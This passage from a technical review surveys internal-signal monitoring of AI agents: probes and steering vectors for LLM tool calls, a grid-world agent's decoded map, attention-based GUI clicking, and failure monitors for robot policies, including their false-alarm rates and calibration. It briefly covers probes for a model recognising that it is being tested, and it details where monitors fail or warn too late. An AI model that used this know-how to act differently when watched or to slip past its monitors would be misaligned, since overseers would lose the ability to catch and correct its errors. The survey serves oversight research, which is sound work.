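Linear probes could often decode both whether a tool was needed and whether the model was about to call one. In the late layers, at the last token before the response, the two probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles, so a change that raises the "need" reading would hardly affect the "call" reading. Cheng and colleagues found that in most mismatches between need and action, the activations reflected the need correctly but the model didn't act accordingly. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap in robots between the object a probe could recover and the object the arm reached for.

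A readout of whether the model needs a tool can still be useful. Sun and colleagues used theirs to insert a short sentence at the start of the model's response, stating either that the model needed a tool or that it did not. This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percent.

### Which tool the model picks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied the choice between tools. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over two or three example requests, then matched each new request to the tool with the most similar average. In their controlled tests, the prompt already contained the beginning of the answer, so the hidden states were read almost immediately before the model named the tool.

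The readout often identified the correct tool, but a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, did about as well using only the request. On a benchmark with ten similar tools, the encoder identified the correct one 75 percent of the time, compared with 43 to 77 percent for readouts of three models' hidden states. As with a robot's instructed target, a readout can identify the correct tool without detecting what the model is about to do.

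Wu and colleagues tested whether the hidden states track the model's own choice by shuffling the list of tools in the prompt, which sometimes led the model to pick a different tool for the same request. A predictor that ignores the order would match each of the two choices equally often. For Gemma 3 4B, the readout from the hidden states matched the choice the model made with that order 172 times and the choice it made with the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, which didn't pass the test the researchers had set in advance. The readout followed the model's own choice in only one of the three models.

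Editing activations worked more consistently. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations made the model call the intended tool in 56 to 78 percent of pairs, depending on which of the eight models was tested. Random vectors of the same length worked in at most 3 of 210 pairs. Qwen 3 4B switched tools in 71 percent of pairs, even though its readout had failed to distinguish the two choices in the shuffling test.

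In the last layer, the edit does little more than raise the score of the first token in the tool's name. It couldn't switch a call from "get_weather" to "get_news", for example, because both names begin with the same token. But in the middle layers of the three models that Wu and colleagues examined closely, it switched more calls than an edit designed only to raise the name's score. Part of the choice therefore seems to form before the model starts preparing the tool's name.

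The model was also more likely to call the wrong tool when a request was about equally similar to the averages for two tools. This predicted errors with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79 on three models.

### A map and a plan in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for multi-step plans. GPT-OSS-20B had to move to a goal square on grids from 7 to 15 squares wide, with varying numbers of walls. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and reasoned before each move.

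The researchers read the activations at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and at the same kind of tokens just after it. Given the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On grids 11 squares wide, a linear probe was right for 39.1 percent of squares and a small neural network for 75.7 percent. The decoded maps were blurry, with several squares around the true position labelled as the agent or the goal. Even on the largest grids, though, the best guess for either was on average less than two steps from its true position.

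After the reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent, but the next move became easier to decode. A separate decoder, trained on the moves the agent actually made, predicted the next one with 41.5 percent accuracy before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. The decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of episodes, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's representations away from the layout and the longer route and towards the immediate action. Taufeeque and colleagues could decode a Sokoban agent's box moves 50 steps ahead, but they scored each move separately, which is less demanding than requiring a whole sequence to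 be right.

Arghal and colleagues then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent of the moves were optimal on that map, but the figures for the five grid sizes imply that about 87 percent were optimal on the true grid. An observer who could see the true grid would therefore gain little from using the decoded map to predict ordinary moves.

The map might be more useful for explaining mistakes. Of the moves that were not optimal on the true grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent often pursued the right goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid. Some of the agreement is probably chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal when there are few walls. Agreement was 88.4 percent on the most open grids where the agent made mistakes and 37.4 percent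 in mazes, where usually only one direction is right. Comparing the mistakes with maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the agreement is specific to the agent's own map.

The researchers also tried to change the agent's moves by copying in activations from a run with the agent or the goal in a different place. Doing this in a single layer, at the tokens that the probes read, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens for the grid or at the last token before the action. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model makes its choice. The activations clearly encode the map, but the evidence doesn't show that the activations the probes read control the agent's moves.

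Some grids gave the agent a reason to depart from its instructions. When there was a key but no door to open, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 67.3 percent of runs. These grids would be a good test of whether a probe can predict a detour, but Arghal and colleagues trained and tested their plan decoder on grids with only the goal.

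A language model can find its way through a grid without forming a clear map of it. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small language models on text descriptions of paths through grids. A model trained on random walks developed a map of the squares by its middle layers, and from layer 8 onwards it no longer depended on the words for the directions travelled. Models trained to produce the shortest path to a goal depended on those words in every layer and developed no clear map.

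### When attention is the click

Agents that operate a computer or phone have to work out where to click from a screenshot. Many write out the coordinates as text, so attention is only indirect evidence of where the click will land. *Decoupling What from Where* (2026) compares click accuracy with the share of attention near the correct element, averaged over all the heads in one layer. The researchers also gave the model the correct answer, so the target's horizontal position was already in the text when the model predicted the vertical one.

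Other methods use attention to choose where to click. *Seg2Click* (2026) describes TAG, an existing method that locates the element an instruction describes by combining attention weights from a pretrained model, without further training. A method can locate that element correctly without predicting where the model would have clicked if it had written the coordinates itself.

*GUI-Actor* (2025) adds an attention head whose weights determine where the model clicks. The model produces a special token when it needs to point at something, and the head is trained to attend from this token to the image patches that the correct screen element covers. *V2P* (2025) builds on this design with training that lowers attention on the background and concentrates it at the element's centre.

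The calculation in *GUI-JEV* (2026) makes the link between attention and action explicit. It uses the same softmax formula as an attention head, with a query for what the model wants to point at and a key for each patch of the current screenshot. The model selects the patch with the largest weight, and a second component picks one of 8 by 8 positions within it. Suppose the screenshot is 40 patches wide, and the model selects column 10 and position 3, counting both from zero. The horizontal coordinate of the click is then

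(8 × 10 + 3 + 0.5) / (8 × 40) ≈ 0.26

or 26 percent of the way across the screen.

In this design, the agent clicks the patch with the largest attention weight, so if it is about to click "Delete" instead of "Save", the largest weight is on "Delete". A head like the one in Park and colleagues' collision filter doesn't guarantee such a match, because the robot's movement doesn't have to depend on it. GUI-Actor guarantees the match only when the weights determine the final selection. It has an optional verifier that chooses among several candidate regions, and when the verifier is on, the agent may not click the region with the most attention.

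The attention weights also become available only when the model has nearly finished computing the action, as with a robot's action chunk. A program could use them to block a click on "Delete", but checking the click's coordinates would work just as well. The weights don't explain the choice either, because GUI-Actor mixes information between patches before it computes the weights.

### New tasks and other models

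The vector that Gong and colleagues computed from coding requests also worked for web searches, database queries and emails. After they adjusted its length for each type of task, adding it produced a tool call in all 300 test cases, and subtracting it prevented the call in all 300. They then tried the original vector in simulated customer-service conversations with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it prevented 36.7 percent of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0 percent of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5 percent of decisions. These experiments show that the vector can still partly control tool calls in long conversations, but they don't measure how well it would predict calls there.

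Sun and colleagues report that their method, which relies on the probe for tool need, transfers well between tasks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports more discouraging results on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Its probes used the activations just before the reasoning to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. The best of ten trained probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions taken from other comparisons had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One scored 0.931 on one benchmark and below chance on another, so a good result on one set of tasks is weak evidence of how well a direction will work on others.

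Moving a probe to another model is harder, because its weights are fitted to one model's activations. Gong and colleagues found a similar tool-call vector in seven models but had to compute it separately for each. Wu and colleagues tried and failed to transfer a tool vector from one model family to another. They had more success with two versions of Gemma 3 4B, from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. When they swapped the two versions' averages, readouts from the middle layers kept 78 to 93 percent of their accuracy. A probe may therefore still work after an update to the same model, but switching to a different model will probably require new labelled examples.

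## How early and how reliably do internal signals warn that a robot is going wrong?

Most monitors that already work on robot policies predict whether the robot will fail, not which object it will go for next. The two predictions coincide only when the robot fails by choosing the wrong object, and how often that happens varies widely. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by type. When GR00T N1.7 attempted tasks from LIBERO-X, a harder benchmark related to LIBERO, 37 percent of its 1,258 failures involved the wrong object. On a real arm running a version of the same policy, only 1.2 percent of failures involved the wrong object, while 57 percent were failed grasps.

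A monitor could therefore predict nearly all of the real arm's failures without information about its next target, and even a perfect readout of that target would miss most of those failures. Failure monitors are still useful evidence because their developers usually report false alarms and alarm times, which studies of next-target readouts rarely do.

### Comparing attention with a successful run

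*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to decide when to stop a robot arm. Each time the policy computes a movement, the monitor weights the attention on each image patch by gradients, so patches with more influence on the movement count for more. It then divides the total among the objects in the picture, as Park and colleagues' collision filter does.

Next, the monitor groups the objects by their role in the instruction. It records the share of attention on the objects the instruction names, on whichever other object gets the most attention, on the remaining objects, and on the gripper. It then takes the square root of each share so that one large share doesn't dominate. For example, if the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl and plate together might get 49 percent of the attention, the stove 16, the other objects 4 and the gripper 9. The four numbers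 would then be 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. If the stove got 49 percent at another moment and the named objects 16, the first two numbers would switch places, and the distance between the two moments would be 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Grouping by role makes different tasks comparable, but it discards information about the next target. When attention moves from the bowl to the plate, the first number can stay the same.

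The monitor compares the resulting sequence with one from a successful run. Successful runs differ in speed, so it uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in one run to several consecutive moments in the other but must keep them in order. If c(i, j) is the distance between moment *i* of the new run and moment *j* of the successful one, the lowest total cost up to that point is

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

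The cost stays near zero if a robot takes twice as long but attends to the same things in the same order. It rises if the robot also attends to the stove along the way, no matter how the method stretches time.

This calculation produces two scores. The first compares the run so far with the best-matching opening stretch of the successful run, and it rises when attention departs from that sequence. The second measures whether the whole sequence has appeared. If an arm stalls halfway, its first score can stay low because the matching allows for waiting, but its second score never becomes good because the sequence remains incomplete.

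Darwish and colleagues set the alarm thresholds from successful runs only, using conformal calibration. This method uses past scores to keep false alarms near a target rate, here 5 percent, if new cases resemble the old ones. At each moment, they subtract the average score of the task's successful runs, and they stop the robot if either score stays above its threshold for three seconds, ignoring the first two seconds of the run.

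### What the attention monitor catches

The test used four policies on ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, with 13 rewordings of each instruction. All four policies succeeded on every original instruction, but rewording alone lowered their success rates to between 48 and 92 percent. Each run lasted at most 20 seconds.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
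| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

The monitor stopped 87 to 100 percent of failures and 3 to 5 percent of successes. The 100 percent figure, for π0.5, is based on only 11 failures, so the true rate could be as low as about 72 percent. The rule can't stop a run before five seconds, and at least half of π0.5's failures triggered it as soon as that limit passed.

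These times are measured from the start of the run. Darwish and colleagues didn't mark when each run went wrong, so the times don't show whether the robot stopped before or after its mistake.

Elapsed time may also have helped the monitor. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, point out that LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A detector that simply counted seconds could therefore look perfect. Darwish and colleagues don't compare their monitor with a timer, but they do apply the same stopping rule to other signals, which should benefit from elapsed time too. The percentages of failures stopped were:

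| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention monitor | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| Attention on named objects only | 51 | 53 | 40 | 82 |
| Robot's movements | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden-state probe | 73 | 100 | 80 | 82 |

Attention on the named objects was a poor signal by itself. A monitor using only this signal stopped just 40 percent of failures on the worst policy. When Darwish and colleagues also aligned the signal in time with a successful run, the monitor stopped 60 to 100 percent of failures, depending on the policy. Much of the full monitor's success therefore comes from tracking the order of events and attention to the competitor and the gripper.

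The movement baseline compares the robot's actions with those of a successful run and doesn't use attention. Across the four policies, it stopped 96 of 118 failures, while the attention monitor stopped 106. Almost all of the difference comes from OpenVLA, and the two methods worked about equally well on the other three policies. The hidden-state probe stopped 93 failures, even though it was the only one of these methods trained on labelled failures.

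In most of the failures that the monitor did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. Some false stops happened because attention moved from the gripper to the target about a second earlier than in the reference run. The monitor treated this as a deviation, although the robot went on to succeed.

Every run was simulated and started with the objects and the robot in the same positions, so the runs tested the monitor on new wording but not on new scenes.

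### A direct test of which object the arm engages

Darwish and colleagues also generated 87 unusual instructions for one LIBERO-Goal scene by combining verbs and objects, such as "put the rack in the stove". A language model classified 24 of them as feasible, but none of the four policies completed any of them. In 43 of its 87 runs, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task it had trained on, much like the policies that followed the scene in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

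There were no successful runs, so the researchers tested a simpler question: whether early attention on a named object predicts that the arm will engage with it. For each instruction, they chose the named object that best matched a familiar task and judged engagement by how close that object was to the robot. OpenVLA engaged with the object in 23 runs. The object's median share of early attention was 0.26 in those runs and 0.06 in the others, and this share separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79.

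Of everything in the study, this comes closest to a test of the next target. The labels record what the arm did, and the arm usually failed to follow the instructions used. But with 23 runs in one group and 64 in the other, the AUC is uncertain by about ±0.12, and the test covers only one policy in one scene. The test also doesn't show which object the arm goes for when it ignores the named one.

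OpenVLA had learned to put the bowl on the plate, so it often handled the bowl when an instruction mentioned the plate. A list of the objects it usually handles in this scene might therefore have predicted engagement as well, but Darwish and colleagues don't compare early attention with such a list or with the arm's early movement.

### Three heads that follow a route

Attention can also warn that a mobile robot has left its route. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (Jeong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied NaVILA, a VLA with 1,024 attention heads. NaVILA receives a written route and pictures from the journey so far.

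The researchers first looked for attention heads that match the pictures to the instruction in order. For the instruction "leave the kitchen, turn left and stop by the sofa", such a head links the oldest pictures to "kitchen" and the newest to "sofa". They then ranked these heads by how much the sharpness of their attention differed between steps on and off the route, and kept the top three.

Their monitor uses entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread:

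H = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the share of attention on each input. The entropy is zero if one input gets all the attention and highest if every input gets the same amount. The monitor averages the entropy over the three heads and divides by the average for the previous ten steps. It raises an alarm if this ratio stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. Because 0.95 is below 1, the monitor can raise an alarm when attention has merely stopped becoming noticeably sharper, even if it isn't spreading out.

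On routes in environments used in training, the attention monitor detected 44.6 percent of deviations and raised false alarms in 11.7 percent of normal runs. It did about as well in new environments, where the figures were 41.9 and 9.6 percent. A simple rule that checks whether the robot has stopped making progress detected 24.5 percent of deviations in familiar environments and 29.6 percent in new ones. But the rule raised about half as many false alarms, so some of the attention monitor's advantage may come from a threshold that is easier to trigger. Jeong and colleagues don't compare the two at the same false-alarm rate.

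The warning also tends to come late. In runs that left the route partway through, the deviation typically lasted nine or ten steps. An alarm needs nine steps, so if those start when the deviation does, the alarm sounds when the deviation is nearly over. On the researchers' physical robot, NaVILA runs about once every three seconds, so nine steps take about half a minute. A warning this slow can still be useful because their system then drives the robot back to its last safe position, but a robot arm about to knock over a glass would need a much faster one.

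### Training a detector on hidden activations

Gu and colleagues trained a small network, SAFE, to predict failure from the last layer of a vision-language-action model (VLA). It needs only one label per run, success or failure, and treats every moment of a failed run as a failure. They tested it on tasks it hadn't trained on, using four combinations of policy and simulator. In LIBERO, they cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest so that SAFE couldn't use elapsed time to predict failure.

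In simulation, the simpler of SAFE's two versions had an average AUC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. On a real arm, its AUC dropped from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones. In two of the four simulated combinations, a measure of how much the planned movements varied did slightly better than the internal signal on new tasks, though it required the policy to generate ten possible movements each time.

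A person watched the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over, and SAFE often raised an alarm before that point. With the policy π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40 percent of failures after the first time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so these alarms probably reflect something about the task or the starting scene that makes failure likely, rather than a mistake in progress. Such an alarm could correctly predict failure without indicating what the robot will do wrong.

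Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, object to SAFE's labels because a robot that drops a pot at the end of a run may have behaved normally until then. They marked when each run first departed from its task. Their detector first learns, without human labels, from warning signs in the robot's movements, such as successive action chunks that conflict or an arm that hardly moves. It then trains on the marked failure times for the 15 percent of runs it was least certain about.

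When trained on three tasks and tested on seven new ones, the better version had an AUC for individual moments of 0.91 for π0, 0.86 for π0-FAST and 0.67 for OpenVLA. For predicting whether a whole run would fail, the AUC for OpenVLA was at most 0.56, close to chance. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, which leaves no overlapping action chunks to compare.

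A detector can get a high AUC on individual moments by recognising that the robot is already stuck, rather than by forecasting the failure, because every moment after a failure begins counts as a failure. At the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the new tasks, the average alarm came before the average start of failure. But many individual alarms could have been late, and someone monitoring a new task wouldn't know the best threshold in advance.

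### Counting only the alarms that come in time

Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as a success only if it comes at or before the failure time, which Google's Gemini model marked from video. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses activations from the vision-language backbone, averaged separately over each camera's tokens and the instruction's tokens. For failed runs, it trains only on the part up to the failure, so that it learns what leads to a failure rather than what a failed run looks like afterward.

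Their main score is the average percentage of failures that a detector catches in time as the false-alarm rate varies from 0 to 40 percent. A signal unrelated to failure would score about 20. They also tested SAFE in the same way, and the last column shows the version that is more similar to VLA-TuG:

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, long LIBERO tasks | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 |
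| GR00T, long LIBERO tasks | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| GR00T, real arm | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

Both detectors did much better than chance on new simulated tasks, but neither clearly beat chance on new tasks with the real arm. Among the LIBERO-X tests, VLA-TuG's advantage was largest for new skills, and the training labels seem to explain much of it. When Podolinsky and colleagues labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure, as SAFE does, VLA-TuG's score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6. The same change made no clear difference on new long LIBERO tasks.

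Podolinsky and colleagues looked for alarm thresholds that would keep false alarms below 20 percent and catch at least 35 percent of failures in time. Their calibration method could support both targets in seven of 14 LIBERO-X experiments. In those seven, VLA-TuG caught 58 percent of failures in time on familiar tasks, with false alarms in 10 percent of successful runs. On new tasks, it caught 37 percent, with false alarms in about 16 percent.

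These experiments support using hidden activations rather than movements to warn of failure. On new LIBERO-X tasks, two methods that rely on planned movements scored 14 to 29, while VLA-TuG scored 39 to 47. But in Darwish and colleagues' tests, comparing a robot's movements with those from a successful run worked about as well as a hidden-state probe. So the value of internal signals depends partly on how good the movement-based alternative is.

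VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure. On new LIBERO-X tasks, it was right 20 to 26 percent of the time, averaged over seven types, compared with 14 percent for always guessing the same type. One of the original categories is "wrong object", but correctly predicting it wouldn't show which object the arm is going for.

Wrong-object failures also leave little time for a warning. In LIBERO-X, they began 5.8 seconds into the run on average, while failed grasps began after 12 seconds. A rule like the one from Darwish and colleagues, which can't stop the arm in the first five seconds, would act too late for many wrong-object failures.

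### When attention spreads within an action chunk

Attention may also indicate how far ahead a planned movement is reliable. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined the 50 actions that their version of π0.5 produces at once. The first few actions attend mostly to a few tokens, while later ones spread their attention over much of the picture, so the entropy of their attention is higher.

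The researchers measured error by comparing each planned action with what a human demonstrator did at that moment. Because later actions are harder to predict, the researchers adjusted for each action's position in the chunk. After that adjustment, entropy correlated only weakly with error (0.214), accounting for less than 5 percent of the remaining variation. But the quarter of actions with the highest entropy had an average error 10.4 times that of the rest.

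Xu, Shan and colleagues use entropy to decide when the robot should look again, not to raise an alarm. When entropy stays close to its maximum, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and takes new pictures. This raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO from 94.9 percent with the best fixed length to 97.3 percent. On three real tasks, it raised success from 31 to 37 of 60 trials, a difference that could be chance. "Error" here means distance from one demonstration, so a different but equally good movement would also count as an error. The signal may help time new pictures, but it doesn't indicate that the arm is heading for the wrong object.

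### How the monitors compare

| Monitor | Signal | Labels needed | Detection | False alarms | Timing | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM (Darwish and colleagues) | Attention by object role | Successful runs | 87–100% of failures | 3–5% | Median 5–12 s after the start | Simulated arm, reworded familiar tasks |
| Navigation heads (Jeong and colleagues) | Spread of attention in three heads | Steps on and off the route | 42–45% of deviations | 10–12% | After nine steps in a row | Simulated routes, familiar and new environments |
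| SAFE (Gu and colleagues) | Last-layer activations | Outcome of each run | AUC 0.78 in simulation, 0.64 on a real arm | Depend on threshold | Often before a person would take over | New tasks |
| FailureSpot (Ma and colleagues) | Hidden activations | Failure times for 15% of runs | AUC 0.67–0.91 for single moments | Depend on threshold | Average alarm before average failure, at the best threshold | Simulated arm, new tasks |
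| VLA-TuG (Podolinsky and colleagues) | Backbone activations | Time and type of each failure | 37% of failures | About 16% | At or before the failure | Simulated arm, new tasks, seven of 14 experiments |

The detection figures can't be used to rank the methods, because some are AUCs and others are shares of failures caught, and an AUC for single moments measures something different from one for whole runs. OGAM's 87 percent includes stops at any time before the 20-second limit, while VLA-TuG's 37 percent includes only alarms that came in time. OGAM was also tested on familiar tasks in new words, which are probably easier than new tasks.

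Figures for the same detector can differ widely between studies. Gu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.73 for the simpler version of SAFE with OpenVLA on new LIBERO tasks. Ma and colleagues got 0.55 with the same policy and set of tasks, but they trained the detector on three tasks instead of seven. They also found that FailureSpot usually did better than SAFE, while Podolinsky and colleagues found the reverse, using a version of FailureSpot they had to rebuild from its published description. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies, but they can still depend on the choice of tasks and on how carefully the researchers reproduced the competing method.

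## What would make an advance warning trustworthy?

A warning about an agent's next target is useful only if it comes in time and is right often enough to act on. None of the experiments described so far establishes both for a robot, but they and related work on language models show what doing so would require.

### The event and the last useful moment

"Going for the wrong object" could mean that the arm turns towards it, touches it or closes the gripper on it. These moments can be more than a second apart, so an alarm that is early by one definition can be late by another. The right definition depends on when the harm occurs. If the wrong object is a full glass, the relevant moment is first contact. If it is a block, the robot can put it back, so the harm may come only when the block drops into a rubbish bin. For an agent that operates a computer, the relevant moment may be a click on "Delete".

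An alarm counts as a warning only if it comes by the point of no return, the last moment at which a command to stop still prevents the harm. A later alarm is a diagnosis, which may help someone clean up or find the cause.

Small differences in how failure time is defined can change which monitor looks best. When a robot froze, the annotators for *SAFE* waited a few seconds before marking a failure, so an alarm during those seconds counts as early. Podolinsky and colleagues tested the effect of such choices by moving every failure time up to two seconds later without changing the detectors. On new LIBERO-X tasks, SAFE's score rose by 3.5 to 4.0 points and that of their own detector, VLA-TuG, by 2.1 to 2.4. On the real arm, VLA-TuG had led by less than a point, and a one-second shift put SAFE ahead.

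A short average detection time also proves little by itself. As *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out, a detector that raises an alarm immediately on every run has a very short detection time but is useless.

### Time to react

The latest useful moment for a signal to appear is

contact time − stopping time − monitoring delay

Suppose the gripper will touch a glass 2.0 seconds into a run and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop. The stop command must then come by 1.8 seconds. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X tests, the policy produced eight actions at a time, at 20 actions a second, so new activations were available only every 0.4 seconds. Running the policy took another 0.05 seconds. If the robot's target changes just after a reading, the monitor can't detect the change until about 0.45 seconds later, so the change must happen within about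 the first 1.35 seconds for the arm to stop in time.

Many monitors also wait for several high readings in a row to avoid false alarms. Requiring three readings instead of one adds 0.8 seconds and moves the deadline to 0.55 seconds. If the robot always finishes its current action chunk before it stops, the deadline can move to 0.15 seconds, when the arm has hardly started. Shorter chunks or fewer confirming readings would allow a later deadline, but a faster probe would make no practical difference because the probe takes only 0.12 milliseconds.

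Deadlines this tight are realistic. On the real arm, wrong-object failures became apparent after 2.0 seconds on average, although there were only three.

### Scenes in which the shortcuts disagree

A good test uses scenes in which the instruction, the robot's habits and whatever stands out in the picture point to different objects. For example, researchers could ask for the bowl in a scene where the robot usually fetches the bottle, put a mug where the bowl usually stands, and place a large, bright box near the camera. A readout will then predict the bowl if it tracks the instruction, the bottle if it tracks what the robot usually fetches in that scene, the mug if it tracks the bowl's usual place, and the box if it tracks visibility. The objects should swap roles between scenes so that none of them is always the right answer.

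The scenes in which Zhang and colleagues changed the request already separate the instruction from the two habits. But the test also needs scenes in which the arm's choice varies, and the readout has to predict that choice better than the best simple rule based on the arm's habits.

Researchers should also report accuracy separately for runs in which the arm departs from its instruction, because a readout that just repeats the instruction will be wrong on all of those runs.

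The test episodes must also be new. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle and trained a probe to recognise the steps just before a failure. The probe's AUC was 0.972, but the training and test episodes shared the same tasks and starting positions, so it may partly have recognised situations from training. They recommend testing on new starting positions, with separate tests for new tasks and new kinds of disturbance.

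### Changing the signal to see whether the choice changes

A readout that passes these tests predicts the choice but may not control it. To test for control, researchers have to change the signal from one object to another and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

Switching a signal off is a weaker test, because a robot that fails without the signal may need it for something other than choosing the object. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) identifies 24 of a model's 720 attention heads as marking where the robot will interact next, and checks them this way, by masking them.

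A readout that predicts where the arm will go but doesn't control it can still trigger an alarm or help an operator decide which runs to review. But editing the readout won't redirect the arm, and the readout can fail without notice if it stops matching the model's choice. For example, blocking π0.5's direct pathway changed where the arm went but hardly changed the model's attention to the moved object.

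Evidence of control isn't enough either: the maze agent's cheese channels partly controlled its route without reliably showing its destination.

Operators can check each next-target prediction within seconds by seeing where the arm goes. They can log every prediction and notice when accuracy falls, as long as they count separately the cases where the arm departs from the instruction.

### How many alarms are right

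Suppose that a robot goes for the wrong object in 20 of 1,000 episodes. A monitor detects 90 percent of these cases and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 980. That gives 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27 percent of alarms are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Here *p* is the share of episodes with a wrong target, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. For most alarms to be right, there must be fewer than 18 false ones, which means *F* is below 18/980, or about 1.8 percent. For nine in ten to be right, *F* can be no higher than about 0.2 percent. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught all 20 wrong targets, only 29 percent of alarms would be right at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

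Showing that false-alarm rates are this low takes many runs. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1.8 percent would take about 165 harmless runs with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.2 percent would take about 1,500.

Alarms can look more reliable in tests with many failures than they would be in ordinary use. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X tests, the policy failed in 58 percent of runs. In the seven experiments where their method, VLA-TuG, could set a threshold, 81 percent of alarms on new tasks were correct. If only 2 percent of runs failed, and VLA-TuG still caught 37 percent of failures in time with a false alarm rate of about 16 percent, at most about 5 percent of alarms would be timely warnings of a failure.

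A high AUC doesn't prevent this problem. Mahato and Ren set their probe's threshold so that 95 percent of the scores from runs with normal pictures fell below it. The probe with the AUC of 0.972 still averaged 3.32 separate warnings per episode on those runs. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes with normal pictures, but a robot that stopped three times per task would be hard to use.

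### What conformal calibration promises

A probe score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90 percent chance. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probe scores matched actual frequencies much better on some datasets than on others. Conformal calibration avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its alarm threshold at the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs. If a new successful run resembles those 19 and all 20 are ranked by their highest scores, the new run is equally likely to take any place. The chance that it ranks first and sets off a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20, or 5 percent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that this limit applies to the whole run, however many steps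 it has.

A lower false-alarm target requires more calibration runs, at least 19 for 5 percent and about 55 for 1.8 percent. The method limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet any target. The limit also holds only on average across possible sets of calibration runs, so the threshold from one set can still be too low. With a 20 percent target, Podolinsky and colleagues measured an average false-alarm rate of 19 percent on familiar tasks, but the rate exceeded the target in six of 14 experiments.

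The promised limit on false alarms no longer applies when new cases don't resemble the ones used for calibration. In the same experiments, the average false-alarm rate on new tasks was 37 percent. In the example with 1,000 episodes, that would mean about 363 false alarms for at most 20 true ones. *SAFE* also had more false alarms than its calibration allowed on three of five benchmarks with new tasks. Even a robot that keeps doing the same task can drift away from its calibration data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as causes, and recommends recalibrating during long deployments.

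Podolinsky and colleagues' more cautious method kept false alarms on new tasks within the 20 percent target in five of the seven experiments where it could set a threshold. Ordinary conformal calibration did so in three of 14. Their method still can't guarantee that false alarms will stay within the target on new tasks.

### When the situation or the policy changes

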